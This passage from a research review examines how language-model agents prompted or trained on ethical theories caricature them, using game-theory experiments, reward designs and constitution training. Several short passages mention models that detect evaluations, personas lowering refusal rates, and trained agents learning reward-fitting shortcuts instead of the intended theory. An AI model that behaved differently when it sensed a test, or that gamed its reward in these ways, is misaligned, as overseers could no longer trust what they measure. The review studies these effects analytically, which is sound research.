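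Safety training is a limited explanation because it should mostly make agents gentler. It could produce a utilitarian who won't harm anyone, or an egoist who gives points away. It doesn't easily explain the ruthless utilitarian, or the selfish agents who did badly in the Battle of the Sexes.

A persona can also make a model refuse less often. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, in a prompt that named the experiment. The model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% with an agreeable persona and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. If ethical personas have the same effect, a model's refusal rate without a persona would overstate how much safety training restricts it when it is told to follow an ethical theory.

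### Telling the explanations apart

Four changes to an experiment would help to separate these explanations. The experimenter can place the theory in a realistic job description that gives no sign of an ethics experiment, or tell the agent that a specialist in the theory will judge whether it applied the theory correctly. The experimenter can also have philosophers rewrite the scoring key, or switch to a model with little safety training. The table shows how each change should affect measured caricature if only one explanation is true.

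| Explanation | Purpose hidden | Specialist to satisfy | Key rewritten | Lightly safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | little change | small fall at most | little change | little change |
| Instruction | falls | falls sharply | little change | little change if it follows instructions equally well |
| Scoring key | little change | may rise, as the old key marks more careful answers wrong | falls sharply | little change |
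| Safety training | little change, unless the model had suspected a safety test | little change | little change | missing behaviour returns |

No published experiment appears to have tried all four changes with agents assigned ethical theories. Rewriting the scoring key is the easiest, because the experimenter can rescore old answers without running the agents again.

Asking the agent to satisfy a specialist is the best way to tell whether the stereotype comes from the training text or the instruction. If the request makes the agent choose correctly, the model must already have known enough about the theory. But the request might also make the agent work more carefully in general, so a control prompt should say that someone with no expertise in ethics will check the work. The experimenter should score the agent's choices rather than its prose, because a model may have a stereotype of what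 specialists like to read.

Finding a suitable model for the last column is harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the open Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes versions from successive stages of training. Comparing these versions would keep the pretraining text the same. But the earliest version follows instructions poorly, and the versions also differ in evaluation awareness. A signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations was already present in the earliest version and became clearer after fine-tuning on example answers.

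### Is a caricature what the instruction asked for?

Some caricatures may be correct responses to a vague instruction. "You are a utilitarian" doesn't specify which version of the theory to use, or whether to apply it or portray someone who holds it. A model that chooses the most recognisable portrayal would give many users what they want, just as a friend asked to play a pirate at a party would be right to put on the accent. Bose takes a similar view of one-sentence personality prompts. A model told that it "values group harmony highly" may conform because it is following that sentence, not because it is simulating an agreeable person.

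This defence works best where the instruction leaves the choice open, as a prompt for a comedy sketch does. A prompt that gives payoffs, asks for a decision and has no audience is much more naturally read as a request to apply the theory. Vagueness about the version of utilitarianism also can't excuse an agent that abandons town A in the earlier aid example, because no version that ranks the plans by total well-being supports abandoning it.

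If a model plays a utilitarian badly in a simple game, the reason is probably not that it can't do the calculations. Wang and colleagues gave four models personas with different ages, occupations and other traits. The personas significantly changed the models' choices in 36% of comparisons in games about sharing and risk, but never changed how consistently the models made budgeting decisions.

Even where the defence holds, the researcher can't attribute the agent's behaviour to utilitarianism. To test whether the vague prompt caused the behaviour, the researcher can add "Apply the theory; don't imitate people who hold it" and rerun the same situations. If the agent now chooses unequal shares, it probably read the first prompt as a request to portray a utilitarian. If it still abandons town A, the instruction is no longer vague enough to justify that choice.

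## Training agents on a theory instead of naming it

A developer can train a model on the choices that utilitarianism supports instead of telling it to be a utilitarian. The model's behaviour then depends less on what it associates with the word "utilitarian". But someone has to write the training examples or choose the rewards, and that person can introduce a stereotype, just as the writer of a scoring key can. The model can also learn a habit that fits the examples, such as always cooperating, without learning the theory behind them.

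### Fine-tuning on optimal play

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* applies both prompting and training to GPT-4o. Its main game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. With no ethical instruction, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover and 98% of the time as second mover after the first had cooperated. In an earlier study, 112 people did so 30% and 31% of the time. People cooperated more when cooperating had a higher payoff, while GPT-4o's behavior hardly changed with the payoffs.

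The researchers then described the agent in its prompt as purely self-interested, or as balancing self-interest with a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. GPT-4o still cooperated a lot under both prompts, and neither made it respond systematically to the payoffs. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini played almost entirely selfishly without either prompt.

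Next, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 400 examples of optimal play by a selfish player, and another on 400 examples for the partly Kantian player in Alger and Weibull's formula, with a degree of morality (k) of ½. Each example stated the agent's aim, listed the payoffs and worked through the calculation. All the examples were sequential prisoner's dilemmas, so the researchers tested whether the training carried over to a trust game and an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes an equal or unequal split and the other accepts or rejects it.

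| Decision | Untrained | Selfish training | Partly Kantian training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperates | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an offer in the ultimatum game | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The selfish agent learned to exploit a cooperator in the game it had trained on, but it didn't apply the same reasoning elsewhere. In one version of the trust game, the receiver can keep 80 points or return some, which leaves each player with 50. An egoist should always keep the points, but across the trust games the agent returned some more than half the time. In the least generous ultimatum game, accepting the unequal offer earns 15 points and rejecting it earns 10. The selfish agent rejected the offer every time, making it less egoistic in this game than untrained GPT-4o, which accepted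 54% of the time.

Its first moves were also poor. With payoffs of T=90, R=45, P=15 and S=10, it estimated that the other player would cooperate 50% of the time in response to cooperation and 47% of the time in response to defection. By those estimates, cooperating was worth 0.50 × 45 + 0.50 × 10 = 27.5 points and defecting 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 ≈ 50, yet it cooperated in every session. The researchers suspect the cause was their training set, which contained many games where cooperating first was the best move.

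The partly Kantian agent did better on an unfamiliar implication. With the same payoffs, two players who always cooperate get 45 points each. If both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, each averages 50, because each is equally likely to move first or second. The formula therefore supports exploiting a player who has just cooperated, which few people would expect of a Kantian. The agent did so 68% of the time, and never in the other five games. This is the best sign in any of these studies that training can teach an implication of a theory that the popular image leaves out.

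But the agent hadn't learned the whole formula. In the next game R is 55, so exploitation by everyone would now cost each player 5 points on average. The agent expected 90% of first movers to cooperate, and it was second mover half the time, so exploiting them would raise its own expected payoff by ½ × 0.90 × (90 − 55) = 15.75 points. With k=½, both effects have equal weight:

$$\tfrac12 \times 15.75 - \tfrac12 \times 5 \approx 5.4.$$

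The result is positive, so the agent should still have exploited cooperators, but it cooperated with all of them. Cooperating would be right only for a player with k above about 0.76. The agent's rejections in the ultimatum game are harder to defend, because nothing in the formula rewards turning down points to punish an unequal offer.

### Self-driving cars and prices

The researchers also asked the agents to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a self-driving car that saves the most lives, and how likely they were to buy one that always protects its passengers. The agents had to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker when the car could save either its passengers or 20 pedestrians.

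| Type of car and companion | Untrained | Selfish training | Partly Kantian training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 |

The paper attributes the selfish agent's changed answer to self-interest. However, the agent is in the car both times, so an egoist should favor the protective car whoever the other passenger is. This agent favored it in neither case. Refusing to risk a relative is closer to family loyalty than to egoism. The partly Kantian agent treated the two companions alike, as a Kantian plausibly should, but the untrained model treated them almost alike too.

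In the last test, two agents repeatedly set prices for similar products that each cost 1 to make. Two selfish sellers who met only once would charge 1.47, and two who maximised their joint profit would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. Untrained GPT-4o charged more than 1.47 with both prompts. With the prompt about undercutting, the agents trained to be selfish set prices scattered around 1.47, and those trained to be partly Kantian often charged less than 1.47.

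The paper suggests that moral preferences may make agents more competitive, but the formula implies the opposite. It is based on the price that would earn a seller the most if both charged it, which is 1.93, and takes no account of customers. With the study's demand equation, two sellers with k=½ should each settle at about 1.71. Prices below 1.47 are good for customers and fit a popular idea of a decent seller, but the training formula doesn't support them. As the result stands, the agent missed this implication completely, but each pairing played only three times, so the result needs repeating.

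### Rewarding totals and a single norm

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out moves and the rewarded ones become more likely, to train Google's small Gemma 2 2B on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly against tit-for-tat. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and contained no moral vocabulary. It also told the model to score as many points as possible, an instruction the moral agents learned to disregard. Training has an advantage here, because prompted agents often have trouble with conflicting instructions of this kind.

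The utilitarian agent's reward was the total payoff in each round.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 4 (total 4) |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 (total 4) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the other player does. An agent can therefore earn the highest reward by always cooperating, without comparing totals, and the trained utilitarian agent seems to have learned to do this. In four new games it cooperated almost every time, including in a coordination game where reaching the highest total required defecting. This is the same mistake an agent would make if it associated "utilitarian" with kindness, although nobody had used the word. If some of the training games had given a larger total for one-sided defection, always cooperating would have earned it less reward.

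The reward that Tennant and colleagues call deontological is a penalty for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round.

| | Other cooperated last round | Other defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | −3 | 0 |

This is a single norm. The penalty doesn't depend on the numbers in the payoff table, so it would stay the same even if defecting no longer harmed anyone. The reward also doesn't depend on the agent's purpose, which is essential to Kant's test. An agent could make a false promise to someone who defected last round, or never help anybody, without losing any reward. The agent almost never broke the norm in the new games, but reliably following one rule doesn't make it a Kantian.

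A third agent was rewarded only for its own points. It learned to defect against tit-for-tat, although steady cooperation would have earned it far more. The reward for each move was that round's payoff, so the training apparently taught the agent to favor immediate points over later ones. It defected too much without having been given a selfish persona.

Some of what the agents learned was tied to particular words. They behaved similarly when "action3" and "action4" replaced the original names, "action1" and "action2", but differently when the meanings of the original names were swapped. An agent that chose based on the payoffs would have picked the same outcomes in both cases.

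### Training on dilemmas with an answer key

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 119 two-option dilemmas on which utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics disagreed. They tested the trained agents on 50 other dilemmas, using a prompt that didn't mention any theory.

| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
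| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The scores look like accuracy rates, but they are shares that add up to 1 across the three theories. If s is how often an agent's choices match each theory's key, the utilitarian score is

$$\frac{e^{s_U/\tau}}{e^{s_U/\tau} + e^{s_D/\tau} + e^{s_V/\tau}},$$

where τ is a constant that the researcher sets. An agent that matched the utilitarian key 80% of the time and the other two keys 40% of the time would score 0.965 with τ=0.1, but only 0.53 with τ=0.5. The utilitarian agent clearly moved a long way towards its key, but 0.964 doesn't mean that it answered 96% of the dilemmas correctly.

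The theories' scores aren't directly comparable. Each dilemma has only two options, so at least two of the three theories must agree on it. If deontology usually agrees with virtue ethics, much of even a perfect deontologist's score will come from choices that virtue ethics also supports. The best scores are also inflated because they come from whichever point in training did best on the 50 test dilemmas. The deontological agent peaked halfway through training and then got worse. An and Du suggest that virtue ethics showed no gain because the model already leaned towards it.

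A bigger problem is that Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to reason from each theory in turn, wrote the answer key, so the agents learned another model's idea of the theories. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the options are to kill him or refuse. The key gives killing as the utilitarian answer. But a utilitarian would also consider what happens to prisoners on both sides once soldiers start killing the wounded. The key's answer is at best debatable, and it matches the stereotype of a ruthless utilitarian.

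The training also rewarded vocabulary. An answer earned 3 points for matching the answer key and lost 1 for missing it. Each of the theory's keywords added 0.3, up to a maximum of 2, which took seven keywords to reach. An and Du set this limit to prevent a wrong choice from outscoring a right one, and it does. But among answers with the right choice, one with many keywords could earn 5 points and a plain one only 3, so the training encouraged agents to borrow the theory's vocabulary even when their choices were correct.

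### Training on constitutions

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* describes agents trained on four constitutions, which are written lists of principles that a model uses to criticise and rewrite answers. The four were based on consequentialism, Kantian deontology, virtue ethics and obedience to humans. The researchers began with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. A larger model revised answers to such requests to follow one constitution, and the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. "Broad" training covered many kinds of harm, while "narrow" training covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

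Refusals carried over well from harassment to other harmful requests. On a wide range of harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers 92% of the time. After training on harassment alone, the rate fell to between 19% and 36%, depending on the constitution. To find out whether the ethical persona carried over too, the researchers asked the models whether they would make various statements typical of each theory. The table shows how often their answers agreed with the theory.

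| Training | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 61% | 93% |
| Deontological, broad | 63% | 16% | 80% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96% | 35% | 89% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94% | 60% | 96% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13% | 82% | 72% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32% | 84% | 76% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 56% | 75% | 86% |

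The training changed the models' professed beliefs about matters it had never covered. Training on the two theories shifted those beliefs in opposite directions, which a general lesson in being good can't explain. But broad deontological training mainly made the model reject utilitarianism and didn't raise its agreement with deontology. The models trained on virtue ethics agreed with it 90% to 95% of the time, which means little because the untrained model already did so 93% of the time.

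The questionnaire can't show whether the models learned the less familiar parts of their constitutions, and a model that did learn them could score lower. A deontologist is supposed to accept a statement describing a duty to follow moral rules "without consideration for what the consequences may be". But the deontological constitution allows exceptions in catastrophic circumstances, so a model that had learned this article would have good reason to hesitate. Similarly, a utilitarian is supposed to reject a statement about always following precise rules even when this sometimes does more harm. But the consequentialist constitution permits rules of thumb and rules whose general acceptance does the most good, and strict rule-consequentialists might accept the statement.

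The training answers may also have taught the models each theory's reasons more than its choices. In the paper's worked example, someone asks how to ruin a coworker's reputation. The answer is a refusal under all four constitutions, but the reason given is the harm under the consequentialist one and the coworker's dignity under the deontological one. If most examples were like this, the models had little chance to learn where the theories require different acts. Having them play the prisoner's dilemma at T=5 and T=7 would be a better test than asking what they believe.

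### Adding a biography instead

A developer can also try to fix a vague prompt by adding detail. *Ethics Training Agents*, which puts GPT-4o agents into students' discussions, first used bare instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective". The answers were underspecified and their language was vague or complicated, so the paper gave each agent an age, a gender, a university subject, a writing style, a short ethical background and a ranked set of values.

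The agents became more distinctive, but not necessarily more faithful to their theories. The deontologist's profile has him stress duties, principles and worst-case scenarios. Worrying about the worst case is a way of thinking about consequences, and it fits the image of a cautious philosophy student better than it fits Kant. In a printed discussion of a contact lens that records what its wearer sees, he proposes using customer feedback to improve the software, which any of the participants could have suggested.

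The designers checked the personas in two ways, both of which a good caricature would pass. They listed three ideas that each persona should contribute at every stage of the discussion and confirmed that the agents raised them. They also asked people in pilot sessions whether each agent seemed distinctive and representative of its perspective.

In the main study, 45 science and engineering students held discussions in groups of three, each with the same three agents. One student said that the agents' ideas reflected their "traits and majors" but didn't connect to deeper ethical thinking. Another valued the agents for bringing in social, technical and governmental viewpoints, which come from their fields of study more than from their theories. Students rated the diversity of the agents' ideas at 2.3 to 2.4 on average on a four-point scale, and the diversity of one another's ideas at 3.1. The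 agents also tended to agree with students. The biographies aren't the only possible cause, because the agents' messages had to be very short, which left little room for reasoning.

A biography can bring in its own stereotypes. To check whether an agent's remarks come from its biography or its theory, an experimenter could swap the agents' biographies and keep their theories the same. If the deontologist starts talking about efficiency when given an engineer's biography, those remarks come from the biography. It would be safer to use the extra words to explain the theory instead, for example that a Kantian must test a rule before obeying it.

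### Using trained agents as a yardstick

Trained agents are most useful for showing what a model can do. GPT-4o cooperated heavily when its prompt described a self-interested agent, but after training on 400 examples it always defected against a cooperator. The model was therefore capable of defecting, and the prompt had failed to make it do so. But prompted agents should still be judged against the theory, not against trained agents. If the partly Kantian sellers were the standard, a prompted agent would be marked wrong for charging 1.71, even though the formula supports that price.

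Before using a trained agent even as a comparison, an experimenter should test it on a game where the habit it may have learned gives the wrong answer. A ten-player public goods game would work well for a utilitarian agent trained only on prisoner's dilemmas. With a multiplier of 3, as in the earlier example, the agent should contribute everything. With a multiplier of 0.8, each contributed token lowers the group's total by 0.2, so the agent should keep everything. An agent that has only learned to be generous will contribute in both games.
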